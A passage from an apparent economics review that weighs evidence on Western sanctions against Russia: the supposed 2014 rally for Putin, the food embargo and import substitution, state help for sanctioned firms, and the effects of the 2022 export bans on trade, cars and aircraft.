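The annexation of Crimea is harder to rule out as an explanation. The sanctions tended to hit harder in regions closer to the West, which may also have felt differently about the annexation. Election results from before 2014 cannot reveal such a difference, because Crimea was not yet an issue for voters. However, the effect was, if anything, larger in regions that traded little with Ukraine, which is evidence against this explanation. The effect also appeared in cities, in rural areas and in regions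 that export little oil or gas. Still, all the districts in a region share a single exposure figure, so the study effectively compares 75 regions, a small number for separating influences that may overlap.

### Polling stations near sanctioned firms

Peeva (2019), in *Did Sanctions Help Putin?*, mapped 361 Russian firms under American or European sanctions and identified 11,068 polling stations within 10 km of at least one of them. She then compared the change in Putin's vote between 2012 and 2018 at these stations with the change at about 47,700 others.

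Putin's average share rose from 55% to 74% near the sanctioned firms and from 67% to 78% elsewhere. Much of this difference reflects the firms' locations, which tend to be large, prosperous cities. When Peeva compared polling stations within the same local area and adjusted for other differences, Putin gained 1.54 percentage points more near a sanctioned firm, or about 287,000 votes. The effect was slightly larger outside Moscow and St Petersburg, but she found no significant effect within those two cities, which hold 60% of the firms.

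The extra votes seem to have depended on local employment. Putin gained votes near firms that had added staff since 2013, though this result was only weakly significant, and gained none near firms that had cut staff. Turnout also rose in the areas that supported him most. Russian newspapers had reported that the authorities planned to use state companies to get out the vote, so some of the increase may have come from managers mobilising their workers, whatever those workers thought of sanctions.

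Peeva's own check on the method raises a more serious problem. She compared the same polling stations between 2008 and 2012, before there were any sanctions, and found that the regime had lost 1.58 points more near the firms that were later sanctioned. This loss is almost as large as the later gain, so these areas may have turned against the regime in 2012, after a winter of large protests, and returned to it by 2018. Peeva thinks errors in matching the 2008 polling stations may explain the earlier loss, and she found no such difference when she compared whole local areas. But her main result comes from differences within those areas, so the second check does not rule out a rebound. It is also unclear why the estimated effect was only 0.47 points within 3 km of a firm, where it should have been strongest.

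Peeva's study is therefore weaker evidence for a rally than that of Gold and colleagues, who found no earlier trend of this kind.

### Why surveys and votes can disagree

Frye found no rally in surveys, while Gold and colleagues found a small one in votes. Both findings can be right, partly because the effect on votes is too small for Frye's surveys to detect. If one Russian in a hundred had switched from the lowest rating of the leadership to the highest, the average rating would have risen by 0.04 points.

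Support in a survey is also different from a vote. A Communist voter might have approved of Putin's foreign policy for years and rated him 4 out of 5, but still voted for the Communists. If sanctions then persuaded this person to vote for Putin, he would gain a vote without any change in his rating.

Frye measured the effect of reminding people of the sanctions. Gold and colleagues compared people whose regions had lost different amounts of trade, and this comparison is closer to the experience of living under sanctions.

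But a comparison between regions cannot show the effect on the country as a whole. Suppose sanctions raised prices and reduced support for the regime by 2 points in every region, but export losses then raised support by 1 point in the regions that had them. Support would be down 1 point in those regions and 2 points in the others, so a difference-in-differences study would show a 1-point gain from exposure even though support had fallen everywhere. The 0.8-point estimate for the average district rests on the assumption that a region with no trade losses would not have reacted to sanctions at all. Frye's surveys and those of Alexseev and Hale are better suited to finding a national effect, and they suggest that it was close to zero or slightly negative.

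Personal hardship may explain part of the remaining disagreement. In Frye's surveys, people in financial trouble became less supportive of the government when he mentioned sanctions. Alexseev and Hale found a backlash against sanctions among the better-off, and Peeva found gains for Putin only near firms that were hiring. All three results fit the idea that sanctions help a leader among people who hear about them but don't suffer from them. The Russian state compensated some sanctioned firms, which may have increased the number of such people.

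The regime gained most support in the regions where trade fell most. This seems to point the other way, but an average loss of 1.7% of exports need not have made many voters noticeably poorer. Gold and colleagues also found the effect in regions whose exports had grown because of sanctions, though they estimated it less precisely. Nobody has followed the same individuals closely enough to test whether those who lost income reacted differently from their neighbours.

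None of these estimated effects was large enough to change who ruled Russia. In 2018 Putin won 77% of the vote at the average polling station in Peeva's data. Gold and colleagues do not conclude that the sanctions failed. Russia kept Crimea and continued to back the separatists in eastern Ukraine, but the sanctions may have delayed or prevented further Russian advances at the time.

### How much of the support was sincere

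Much of the 2014 surge may have consisted of people pretending to support Putin. In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade?*, Hale (2021) argues that a rally can spread through conformity. Some people might claim to support the president only once 70% of others seem to. If the annexation wins over enough people to reach that level, they join in, which raises apparent support and draws in those who were waiting for 75%. Television and social media speed this up by showing people what everyone else appears to think.

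Hale used repeat interviews to detect people misreporting their views. Researchers interviewed 1,027 Russians in 2012, soon after the presidential election, and interviewed the same people again in 2015. Hale counted as "ralliers" those who did not report voting for Putin when asked in 2012 but said in 2015 that they would vote for him. When asked again in 2015 how they had voted in the 2012 election, about three quarters of the ralliers said they had voted for Putin.

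Some of the people who misreported their vote may have misremembered, since people tend to adjust their memories to fit their present views. They might also have lied about the past while sincerely supporting Putin now. To test this, Hale used a question about how much people trusted Putin, on a scale from 0 to 10. Half the respondents heard a version that mentioned that Crimea had rejoined Russia. The mention increased trust among people whose support seemed sincere, even though their ratings were already above 9. It had no significant effect among the 97 people who had misreported their vote. This suggests that Crimea had not really won them over, though Hale calls the result "far from definitive" because the group was so small.

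In the same surveys, the share of Russians who thought that a majority of the country approved of Putin rose from 47% in 2012 to 84% in 2015. People who believed this in 2015 were much more likely to have rallied, as Hale's theory predicts. But the belief predicted sincere rallying as strongly as insincere rallying, and holding it in 2012 did not predict either. Some people may have come to support Putin first and then assumed that others felt the same way.

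Hale's estimate applies only to people who joined the rally, and most of Putin's supporters had backed him before Crimea. Costik (2022), in *Increased but Insincere Support?*, describes the surge as a rise from 60% to 80% of the population. If three quarters of the newcomers were insincere, sincere support would have risen only from 60% to 65%. The 65% figure is a rough lower estimate, since some people who misreported their past vote may have changed their minds.

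Other researchers found that more of the support was sincere. In *Affect and Autocracy*, Greene and Robertson used a panel survey from shortly before and after the annexation and argue that emotion helped create genuine support. Hale accepts that this also happened, but thinks it was mainly among people who already favoured Putin. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022) report that list experiments, which hide individual answers, also suggested in 2015 that most of Putin's support was real. When they repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, the results were less clear.

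They also tested the method by using a list experiment to measure support for Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, about whom Russians have little reason to lie. The estimate was nine percentage points below the 60% who said directly that they supported him. List experiments can thus make support look insincere when it is not. An error of this size is large enough to hide much of the difference between a sincere surge and an insincere one.

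Insincere support can still protect a leader from the pressure that sanctions are meant to create. Someone who is unhappy about the economy but believes that 84% of the country backs the president has little reason to protest. Galtung saw the same problem among white opponents of the Rhodesian government. But such support may disappear quickly if people discover how many other people were pretending.

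## Russia's food embargo and import substitution programme after 2014

The sanctions of 2014 did little for Putin's popularity, but Russian farms and food factories expanded quickly afterwards. By 2018 the country was producing far more pork, poultry and cheese than in 2013 and importing much less. In August 2014 the Russian government had banned most food from the countries that had sanctioned it, although the West had never stopped selling food to Russia. The ban was a counter-sanction, meaning a restriction that a target imposes on the sender in reply, and it, rather than the Western sanctions, protected Russian farmers during this import substitution.

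The ban covered meat, fish, dairy products, vegetables, fruit and nuts, with exceptions such as baby food. The ban was retaliation, but it also suited an older policy. *Russian Agricultural Industry under Sanction Wars* (Lukyanova and Zeynalov, 2022) cites estimates that Russia had been importing 30–50% of its food, and in 2010 the government adopted a Food Security Doctrine to reduce this dependence. Farmers were also about to face stiffer European competition because Russia had joined the World Trade Organization, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Import Substitution Has Not Been a Great Success*. The dispute with the West gave the government a justification for keeping that competition out.

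The fall of the rouble also protected Russian producers. The oil price dropped by about $50 a barrel between mid-2014 and mid-2015, and the rouble fell with it, which made all imports more expensive. Comparing Russian output before and after 2014 therefore mixes the effects of Western sanctions, the food ban and cheap oil.

### A programme that began before the main sanctions

Import substitution had been a vague official aim for years. In 2009 Putin said it made no sense for the economy as a whole if Russia could buy imports cheaply. He changed course on 14 May 2014, when he told the government to work out which imports Russian producers could competitively replace. He also asked for a list of goods that public bodies would have to buy from the Eurasian Economic Union, a Russian-led trade bloc.

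Connolly and Hanson (2016), in *Import Substitution and Economic Sovereignty in Russia*, note that these orders came after the first asset freezes and travel bans but before the more damaging sanctions of that summer, though they accept that Putin may have expected those sanctions. The only earlier discussion they found in official records was a meeting in April 2014, at which he worried about losing military supplies from Ukraine. The programme thus began as a precaution against being cut off, before Russia had lost access to most of the goods it covered.

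The government used several instruments:

- **Sector plans.** The industry ministry approved plans for 20 industries, which listed about 2,000 products and technologies for Russian firms to replace, according to Simachev, Kuzyk and Zudin (2016), in *Import Dependence and Import Substitution in Russian Manufacturing*. The plans set targets for reducing import shares.
- **Procurement rules.** Public bodies could not buy a foreign medicine if suppliers in the trade bloc offered at least two equivalents. Similar restrictions applied to many kinds of equipment.
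- **Cheap credit.** A new Industrial Development Fund lent companies 50–700 million roubles for seven years at 5% interest. Inflation was above 10%, so borrowers would repay less in real terms than they had received.
- **Farm support.** Agricultural subsidies rose from 166 billion roubles to 253 billion in 2014.

In 2015 Putin promised 2.5 trillion roubles for import substitution, about 3% of annual GDP. By one account, only 235 billion of this would come from the federal budget and the rest from unnamed private sources. The government planned 2,059 projects for 2016–2020, so even the full sum would have averaged only 1.2 billion roubles (about $20 million) per project. Connolly and Hanson compare the programme's funding with the 1.88 trillion roubles that the state set aside for military orders in 2015 alone.

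The programme also put little pressure on companies to become competitive. South Korea and Taiwan had combined protection at home with a strong push to export, which forced their firms to match foreign rivals. Putin said Russia's circumstances were different and that its producers would have a guaranteed home market. He wanted the state to be able to buy 30% of a supported project's output without competitive bidding. In 2015 prices in state contracts rose by 55% for road graders, 59% for minibuses and 82% for trailers. The weak rouble and general inflation probably explain part of these increases, but one would also expect prices to rise when buyers have fewer sellers to choose from.

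### What happened to food production

The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, estimated that imports fell from 36% of private food consumption in 2014 to 21% in the second quarter of 2017. For the banned types of food, the import share fell by about 10 percentage points within months and then changed little. Farmers could hardly have built new capacity that quickly, so much of the early drop probably came from the loss of imports rather than higher domestic output.

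*Counter-sanctions and the Russian economy* (Skrypnik, Zaytsev and Ryazanov, 2019) avoids this problem by dividing the increase in Russian output by the fall in imports. A result of 100% means Russian producers made up for all the lost imports. The table shows changes in thousands of tonnes between 2013 and 2018.

| Product | Change in imports | Change in Russian output | Lost imports replaced | Import share, 2013 | Import share, 2018 |
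|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork | −558 | +1,369 | 245% | 32% | 2% |
| Poultry | −304 | +746 | 246% | 13% | 5% |
| Tomatoes | −278 | +671 | 242% | 28% | 17% |
| Cheese and curd | −168 | +217 | 129% | 35% | 21% |
| Fish | −343 | +258 | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Butter | −54 | +40 | 74% | 39% | 25% |
| Beef | −312 | +58 | 18% | 73% | 54% |

These figures imply such low meat output that they probably cover only industrial plants and leave out small farms and households. If so, they overstate Russia's dependence on imported meat, especially beef.

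The import share of beef dropped by 19 percentage points, but Russian producers replaced less than a fifth of the missing imports. Beef consumption fell by 28%, partly because poorer households switched to pork and chicken.

The geographer Natalya Zubarevich, whom Connolly and Hanson cite, attributes the gap between beef and other meat to how long investments take to pay back. Investments in pigs and poultry pay back fairly quickly, but cattle take five to seven years, and no investor could be sure that the ban would last that long. Beef and dairy herds shrank while almost every other branch of farming grew. The agriculture ministry wanted the country to be self-sufficient in meat, milk and vegetables by 2020. By 2018 Russia had almost reached that goal for pork and poultry but was well short of it for beef, butter and tomatoes.

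### How much of the growth came from the ban

Pork and poultry are the most impressive results in the table, but they are weak evidence for the effect of the ban. Output of both had been rising since the early 2000s, and pork imports had been falling sharply since 2012. Skrypnik and colleagues attribute most of the output gains to support programmes that began long before 2014.

The case is stronger for cheese. The countries under the ban had supplied 62% of Russia's imported cheese and curd at the start of 2014, and by one estimate the ban reduced these imports by an extra 24% a year. Greenhouse vegetable production also began to grow faster around 2016, after heavy investment, though the weak rouble helped there too.

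Skrypnik and colleagues also calculate that the ban accounted for all the growth of the protected food industries in 2014. This is hard to accept, because the ban was in force for less than five months of that year and the calculation assumes that Russian producers replaced every tonne of imports lost to the ban. It also relies on forecasts from ten or fewer years of data.

Wheat is a useful comparison because Russia never banned wheat imports. Its wheat exports grew strongly after 2015, and by 2017–18 it was the world's largest exporter, with more than a fifth of world exports. Russian farming could therefore expand without an embargo when the rouble was weak and harvests were good.

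For some products, the ban mainly changed which countries Russia imported from. By 2017–18, other countries had fully replaced the banned suppliers of citrus and stone fruit, so Russian growers gained nothing. For pork, poultry, fish and cheese, other countries replaced only about 25–45% of the lost imports, which left more room for Russian producers.

### What consumers paid

In *Bearing the cost of politics*, Hinz and Monastyrenko used difference-in-differences to compare monthly prices of banned foods with those of other goods. They estimate that the ban raised the prices of banned foods by 7.7–14.9% in the short run and by an average of 2.6–8.1% until at least 2016. The ban began in August, when food prices usually fall, and a memo for PONARS Eurasia suggests that this hid some of the increase at first.

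These estimates may be too low, because the ban may also have raised the prices of the comparison goods. Hinz and Monastyrenko found signs that it made goods not covered by the ban more expensive, for example because food companies use banned products as ingredients.

Economists led by a team at the Centre for Economic and Financial Research in Moscow estimated that the embargo cost Russian consumers 445 billion roubles a year in 2013 prices. The Moscow Times' *Putin's Counter-Sanctions Cost Russians $70 Per Person Every Year* (2019) converts this to almost $10 billion at 2019 prices. Some of the extra money consumers paid went to Russian farmers and food companies, so not all of it was a loss to the country. The programme made Russia less dependent on Western food, but the researchers concluded that the costs to consumers far outweighed the benefits.

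### Why machinery lagged behind

Outside food, the import share of consumer goods stayed above 40%. Machinery imports rose from late 2016 as the economy recovered. Skrypnik and colleagues calculate that machine-building and related industries reduced economic growth in 2015 and 2016 and added almost nothing to it in the next two years. Even the successful farms, including those whose pork had replaced imports, depended on foreign suppliers for up to 80% of their machinery and some other supplies.

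A lack of know-how was one obstacle to import substitution. In autumn 2015 Simachev and colleagues surveyed managers at 658 manufacturing companies. About 85% of the companies used imported products, technology or services, and about two thirds depended on them heavily, mainly for machinery and equipment. The most common reason was that no Russian equivalent existed. Where one did, managers complained that it was poor quality or didn't meet their technical requirements. High-tech and successful companies were the most dependent, so restricting imports would have most harmed some of the country's best manufacturers.

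Foreign components were another problem. In Russian machine-building, imported inputs rose from 13.4% of producers' costs in 2006 to 36.5% in 2013. If the rouble lost half its value, a foreign machine would cost twice as much in roubles, but the Russian manufacturer's own costs would also rise by more than a third. Imported components also make official claims of success hard to check. A car factory can report that it buys every part from Russian suppliers even if those suppliers import what goes into the parts. Connolly and Hanson report that companies put more effort into hiding such imports once import substitution became a political priority.

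A manufacturer of advanced equipment also needs high sales to recover its design costs. Russian firms sold their machinery mostly at home, where demand rose and fell with the oil price, and few could make up for a bad year by exporting. The state spread its money over hundreds of projects, and total investment in the economy had been declining since 2013. Even without these problems, four or five years was probably too short for such industries to catch up.

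But comparing food with machinery isn't a fair test of which is easier to replace, because Russia banned Western food, whereas Western governments restricted only some kinds of machinery. Most Russian companies could still buy the foreign machines they preferred, so Russian manufacturers had less to gain from developing substitutes. The poor results before 2022 show that subsidies and procurement rules achieved little while imports remained available, but not what Russia could have made if it had been cut off. However, *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the much broader restrictions of 2022, also points to large losses that other Russian firms did not make up.

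Simachev and Fedyunina (2024) found in *Import Substitutions and the Western Sanctions in the Russian Economy* that some of Russia's imports shifted from the West to the East after 2014, and that import substitution had ambiguous results outside farming and food. They list an industry's distance from the technological frontier among the factors that shaped how sanctions affected it.

### How the state shielded sanctioned companies

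The "smart" sanctions of 2014 targeted companies and businessmen close to the Kremlin. In *The Sword and the Shield*, Ahn and Ludema (2017) modelled how a government might shield the firms it considers most important, or "strategic". They found that sanctioned firms lost revenue, assets and staff relative to similar firms that were not sanctioned, especially in industries that relied on Western services. Strategic firms did better than other sanctioned firms, which they interpret as a sign that the state was protecting them. They count the cost of this protection as a substantial part of the damage that sanctions did to the regime.

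In *Sanctions and Misallocation. How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost*, Nigmatulina (2023) used accounts from about 600,000 Russian firms between 2012 and 2020 to compare each sanctioned firm with others in the same narrow industry. This removes the effect of industry-wide shocks, such as the fall in the oil price. In one draft, sanctioned firms gained 35% more capital and 21% more revenue than other firms after sanctions began. The estimated gain in capital ranges from about 32% to 38% across drafts.

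The two studies differ partly because Ahn and Ludema included foreign companies owned by sanctioned Russians, some of which had to close. Their data also ended in 2016, before much of the state's help had taken effect. University of Florida's *Sanctions on Russia's businesses haven't worked* (2023) describes further research with a similar pattern, in which sanctioned firms suffered modest losses at first and then adapted, some with government support.

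Nigmatulina found that the help took three forms. Sanctioned firms became more likely to win government contracts, and the value of those contracts rose by about 40%. Their short-term loans grew by about 10%. They also became slightly more likely to receive subsidies, but her estimate of how much the subsidies grew relies on only 12 sanctioned firms.

This state support made the economy less efficient because the sanctioned firms already had too much capital for what they produced. Nigmatulina gives a simplified example in which another unit of capital would produce $5 at Rosneft, a state oil company, and $10 at Lukoil, a private one. Each unit that the state steers to Rosneft instead of Lukoil reduces the country's output by $5. She estimates that sanctions and state support together reduced Russian productivity by 0.1% to 1%, depending on the model.

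Whether sanctions caused the firms' gains is less certain. Western governments chose these firms for their closeness to the state, which might have brought them more business after 2014 anyway. For example, the businessman Arkady Rotenberg came under sanctions in 2014, and in 2015 his company won a 223 billion rouble contract to build a bridge to Crimea. Russia had annexed the peninsula and would probably have wanted the bridge and hired a well-connected builder even without sanctions. Nigmatulina found that sanctioned firms had followed much the same trends as others before 2014, but this does not rule out favours that began with the annexation. She also found larger gains among military suppliers, which may partly reflect Russia's preparations for war.

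Keerati thinks that banks did more than the government to help the sanctioned firms (*The Unintended Consequences of Financial Sanctions*). These firms could no longer borrow abroad, so they turned to Russian banks. The extra demand pushed up interest rates, and banks favoured large companies that seemed likely to survive a crisis. Smaller firms had trouble getting credit. On average, sanctioned firms' assets shrank by 29% less than those of other firms. Nigmatulina doubts that market incentives explain this, because the state controls most of the banking industry. Market incentives and government support could easily have worked together.

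Keerati found that the sanctioned firms shrank, but by less than their competitors. The sanctions were designed to spare the public, but Keerati estimates that they reduced the welfare of Russian households by about 1%.

### Who gained from isolation

People who profit from sanctions may try to prolong them or block the concessions that would end them. If they have influence, a sender's offer to lift sanctions becomes less attractive to the target's government.

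In Russia, the farmers and food companies that invested because of the food ban were the most likely to want it kept. A cheesemaker who had built a factory in 2015 could lose it if European cheese returned. Pork producers had less to fear, because by 2020 they were exporting 200,000 tonnes a year to 15 countries, but even they might have wanted to keep European competitors out of their home market.

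Sanctioned companies had different interests. They gained from state contracts and domestic credit, and presumably wanted to keep these while borrowing abroad again. Manufacturers that needed Western machines had good reason to oppose isolation, as did some officials. Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev chaired the government's import substitution commission, but an article published under his name in October 2015 argued that sanctions would end sooner or later and that Russia would inevitably return to cooperation with the West.

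Nigmatulina concludes in her slides that sanctions left Russia's elites "empowered, rather than 'split'". Her data show that companies close to the state gained resources, but they don't cover what the owners asked the government to do. The studies of the food ban don't trace any lobbying by farmers either. The ban was still in force in 2022, eight years after it began. A farm lobby might explain this, but the government also had little reason to lift its counter-sanctions while the West maintained its own sanctions.

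## Russia under the sanctions of 2022

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and Western governments responded with far harsher sanctions than those of 2014. They froze more than $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, cut major banks off from the SWIFT payment system and banned the sale of thousands of products to Russia. The import substitution programme that began in 2014 now had to replace goods that Russia could no longer openly buy.

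### What the export bans did to imports

Thirty-five countries banned some exports to Russia, and the bans covered 36% of Russia's imports by pre-war value. Germany banned about $25 billion of the goods it had sold to Russia in 2021 and allowed the other $7 billion. Egorov and colleagues compiled the bans by hand and matched them to Russian customs records of individual shipments.

The members of the coalition did not all ban the same products. The EU and British lists were much alike, but the EU's had little in common with those of Canada, Australia or Taiwan. Russia could therefore often buy from one country a product that another had banned, which made a difference-in-differences comparison possible. In simplified notation, Russia's imports of one product from one country in one quarter are

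log(imports) = θ × Banned × After + A + B + C

Banned equals 1 if that country ever banned that product, and After equals 1 once the war has begun. A is the usual level of trade in that product with that country. B covers anything that affected trade in the product from every source in that quarter, such as a jump in the army's demand for radios. C covers anything that affected all trade with the country, such as cancelled freight routes. θ is the effect of the ban after accounting for A, B and C.

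Suppose Russian imports of unbanned German goods fell by 40% because of general disruption, and imports of pumps from countries that had not banned them stayed the same. If imports of banned German pumps fell by 73%, they would be at 27% of their old level instead of the expected 60%. The ban would have cut them by 55% from that expected level.

Egorov and colleagues found the same average effect. The fall was 32% in the second quarter of 2022 and 72% by the end of 2023. Banned and unbanned imports had followed the same path before the war, which supports comparing them. A second method, which compared imports shortly before and after each ban, gave an average fall of 59%.

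Russian buyers obtained banned products through places that stayed on good terms with Russia. Egorov and colleagues identified ten such places, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan, and excluded their sales of these products from the first comparison. Those sales had more than tripled by the end of 2023. Russian customs forms record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so the researchers could tell a German pump resold by a Turkish trader from a pump made in Turkey. Nearly all of the increase came from resale, and about two thirds of it consisted of goods made in the countries that had imposed the bans.

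Russia's imports from all countries of products that at least one country had banned fell by 27% through 2023, relative to similar products that nobody had banned. Other suppliers and routes had made up for about half of the loss. The method based on the dates of the bans gives a fall of about 18%. Importers might have relabelled banned goods as similar products, which would exaggerate the drop, but the estimated drop was even larger when the researchers used other countries' export statistics with broader product categories.

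The bans did not stop Russia from getting the parts it wanted most. Ukrainian military intelligence has published a list of components that Russia needs for its weapons, and imports of these did not fall measurably and may have risen. Demand for them was unusually high, so the bans could still have raised their cost or kept imports below what the army wanted. But a ban can cut trade in thousands of products and still fail to deny the target a few that its government is determined to get.

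### Did Russian companies fill the gap?

Egorov and colleagues used the accounts of more than two million Russian firms to compare those that had imported soon-to-be-banned goods before the war with those that had not. Only 2.5% of firms had imported such goods. The revenue of these importers fell by about 14% relative to that of other firms in the same broad industry, and it was no closer to recovery in 2023 than in 2022. Importers in science and technology lost about 18%. Importers that supplied the military lost about as much as the other importers of these goods.

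These figures are a direct test of import substitution, because successful substitution would have limited the damage visible in company accounts. Firms that lost foreign supplies could have bought Russian ones and kept producing. If they couldn't, rivals that didn't need the imports could have taken over their customers, or new companies could have entered the market.

The evidence points against all of these. The weight of goods that exposed firms received by rail from within Russia fell by 16%, whereas switching to Russian suppliers of heavy goods should have raised it. To check for gains by rivals and newcomers, Egorov and colleagues calculated each industry's total revenue, using about the finest industry categories available. An industry whose exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 10% of its revenue relative to others. It also had fewer firms filing accounts and, if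 anything, fewer new entrants.

The losses spread from firms that had relied on banned imports to companies that had imported nothing. Companies that bought from these exposed firms lost about half as much revenue as the exposed firms did, and companies that sold to them lost about a quarter as much. After 2014 the state had helped sanctioned firms with extra contracts, but in 2022 the value of government contracts won by exposed firms fell by 31%.

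The 14% is a loss relative to other firms, so it is compatible with the economy's growth of 4.1% in 2023 and 4.9% in 2024. If other firms' revenue grew by 20% and that of exposed firms by 3%, the estimate would be about 14% even though both groups had grown. Government spending also rose by an average of 15% a year between 2022 and 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, and the war industries expanded rapidly. The study explains which firms lost most from the bans but does not estimate how fast Russia would have grown without them.

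The company accounts are also limited because they cover only the firms that used banned goods. Import substitution may also occur among firms that make substitutes for those goods. A Russian pump maker could have doubled its output even if some factories that needed German pumps still failed.

### Russian output of 22 technology products

*Recent trends in Russia's import substitution of technology products* (2024), by BOFIT economist Heli Simola, compares Russian output and imports of 22 products, mostly electrical and electronic, from January 2017 to March 2024. IntelliNews' *Russian struggling with import substitution, study finds* gives the results by product.

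| Outcome | Number of products | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Russian output rose strongly while imports fell | 6 | Lead-acid batteries, thermostats, alarms, computer parts |
| Russian output rose, but by less than imports fell | 2 | Printed circuit boards, parts for motors and generators |
| Little overall change in supply | 5 | Electric batteries, cards with a magnetic stripe |
| Russian output failed to replace lost imports | 9 | Integrated circuits, coaxial cables |

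Simola found no clear link between how complex a product was and whether Russia replaced it. Manufacturers failed to replace imported cables, which are simple, but did replace some fairly advanced radio equipment. The army's demand for radios may have helped, but the study has no comparison group to separate the effect of that demand from the effect of the bans.

Most of the figures for the six successes are in roubles, so higher prices account for some of the growth, but they can't account for all of it, because the value of some products' output rose by 100–700% in two years. A factory that assembles computer parts from Chinese components would also count as a success by this measure. 22 products are also too few to represent an industry. Simola concluded that import substitution was limited and that companies had mostly turned to similar goods from other countries.

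After two more years, *Revisiting Russian war-time import substitution* (Simola, 2026) still found that heavy investment in priority industries had brought only limited progress. In many industries, output had fallen and dependence on imports had grown. In the first 11 months of 2025, production of machinery and equipment fell by 6% and of electrical equipment by 5% (BOFIT, 2026), while manufacturing as a whole grew mainly because of military orders. High interest rates had also reduced demand for civilian machinery, so a lack of technical skill does not fully explain the decline.

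Russian officials seem to share much of this assessment in private. The Financial Times' *Russia struggles to shake reliance on foreign technology imports* describes a Russian document according to which the country remains critically dependent on imports for machinery, drones and energy production. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service's *The kremlin's Plans for Import Substitution Are Collapsing* (2026) attributes to Russia's economy ministry figures of 15% technological independence in high-speed rail and 30% in shipbuilding, against targets of 70–90% in strategic industries by 2030. Ukraine has reason to publicise bad news about Russia, but these figures agree with Simola's findings.

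Chips are among the hardest goods to replace. Russia plans to move from 90-nanometre manufacturing to 14-nanometre by 2030, according to IntelliNews' *Russia fails to lower dependency on tech imports*. Smaller numbers mean more advanced processes, and leading foreign companies reached 14 nanometres around 2014. The state has budgeted 250 billion roubles (about $3.3 billion) for 2026–2028, while the United States invested almost $14 billion in chip manufacturing in 2024 alone.

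### The turn to Chinese suppliers

By August 2022 the Russian government was no longer trying to make everything at home. It now spoke of "technological sovereignty", which allowed imports from friendly countries. Bank of Finland (2022) noted that this had not yet worked, because technology imports had also fallen from countries that had imposed no sanctions, including China, Malaysia and Vietnam.

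According to Egorov and colleagues, Russia's monthly imports from countries that did not impose sanctions dropped from $12 billion to $8 billion at the start of the war, then rose to around $15 billion. Imports from the sanctioning countries fell from about $15 billion a month to $5 billion and kept declining. In *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products*, Simola (2023) found that sales from Central Asia and the Caucasus had grown fastest, but that China was by far the largest supplier.

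China's exports to Russia dipped in 2025 and then grew by over 20% in the first half of 2026, to $61 billion, as BOFIT (2026) reported from Chinese customs data. Russia's goods imports from all countries were $66.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the second quarter was similar, China supplied roughly 45% of Russia's goods imports in the first half of the year. Its share is higher for some critical goods, and Ukrainian intelligence puts it at about 90% for microchips.

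This can be true even though Egorov and colleagues found that goods made in friendly countries replaced few of the banned ones. Their method would miss much of a broad move to Chinese suppliers, because the term C removes any growth common to all of China's sales to Russia. If China had doubled its sales of both banned and unbanned products, the estimated effect would be zero. In their unadjusted figures, Russia bought more of the banned types of product both from factories in non-sanctioning countries and through resale. Resale through third countries was the specific response to the bans, while trade as a whole moved towards China.

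Russia paid high prices for some of these goods. Iikka Korhonen and Heli Simola calculated that between 2021 and 2024 China's prices for export-controlled products rose 87% on sales to Russia and 9% on sales elsewhere. Egorov and colleagues found no such jump in the average price of banned products through 2023. They measured price as value per kilogram across all suppliers. This average could stay flat if Russian buyers paid more for each item but switched to cheaper kinds.

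Chinese companies have been much less willing to invest in Russia than to sell to it. *Russia's ever-increasing economic dependence on China* (Simola, 2025) describes new Chinese investment as scarce. This makes it harder for Russia to turn Chinese supply into its own production, and gives China some of the leverage that the West has lost, as South Africa gained leverage over Rhodesia.

Some of Russia's import substitution may not last. In the first quarter of 2026 a stronger rouble made foreign goods cheaper, and imports of machinery, equipment and vehicles rose by 12%. The analysis site Re: Russia called this "reverse import substitution". The bans on Western goods remained in force, but Russian manufacturers now had to compete with affordable Chinese products.

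### Cars

Car production shows how hard it can be to tell import substitution from supplier substitution. Russian factories built about 1.4 million passenger cars in 2021, many of them foreign models with foreign parts. In 2022 Western, Japanese and Korean carmakers left, parts ran out, and output fell to about 450,000. For a time the country's largest carmaker, AvtoVAZ, sold its Lada Granta without airbags or anti-lock brakes. Renault gave up its Moscow factory, which then began assembling a Chinese design under the old Soviet name Moskvich.

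Chinese imports filled the gap first and came to dominate car sales. The Russian government tried to slow them by sharply raising the recycling fee on imported cars in October 2024 and again in January 2025. China's car exports to Russia halved in the first half of 2025, according to BOFIT (2025).

Domestic car output recovered part of its losses. A forecast reported in Lenta.ru's *В России спрогнозировали объемы автопроизводства* (2026) implies that Russia built about 670,000 cars in 2025. Xinhua's *Russia's passenger car production up 27 pct in first 9 months* (2026) reports the industry minister's announcement that Russia built nearly 660,000 cars in the first nine months of 2026, up 27% from a year earlier. If output grew by 27% over the full year, the 2026 total would be around 850,000, still about 40% below the 2021 level.

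A growing share of the cars made in Russia are Chinese. Analysts cited in Kommersant's *Это ли не China* (2026) estimated that Chinese brands, including those sold under Russian names, made up 15–25% of Russian car production in 2025, and expected the share to rise in 2026. A car that a Russian factory assembles from Chinese parts counts as domestic output, so the production figures overstate how much Russia has learned to make. Most of the cars were still Russian models, though, and assembly keeps factories and workers in the industry.

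Carmakers' decision to leave contributed as much to the collapse as any government ban, and the recycling fee probably explains much of the recent growth. As with the food embargo of 2014, Russian producers gained most once their own government kept competitors out. President Putin seems unsure how far those gains will go. In autumn 2026 he predicted that Russians "will all soon be driving" Chinese cars (The Moscow Times, *Putin Says Chinese Cars Are Cheap*, 2026).

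### Airliners

China could not replace Boeing and Airbus in the same way, because its own new airliner, the C919, uses Western engines. Russia therefore had to make its own airliners, and its main hope was the MC-21, a jet for up to 211 passengers designed with many foreign parts, including its engines. Roslyakov (2026), in *Russia Is Betting on the MC-21 to Reverse Its Aviation Decline*, reports that sanctions forced the manufacturer to replace the engines, composite wing and other components with Russian ones, some of them heavier and more expensive. A version with Russian engines had already made its first flight in December 2020, before the 2022 sanctions.

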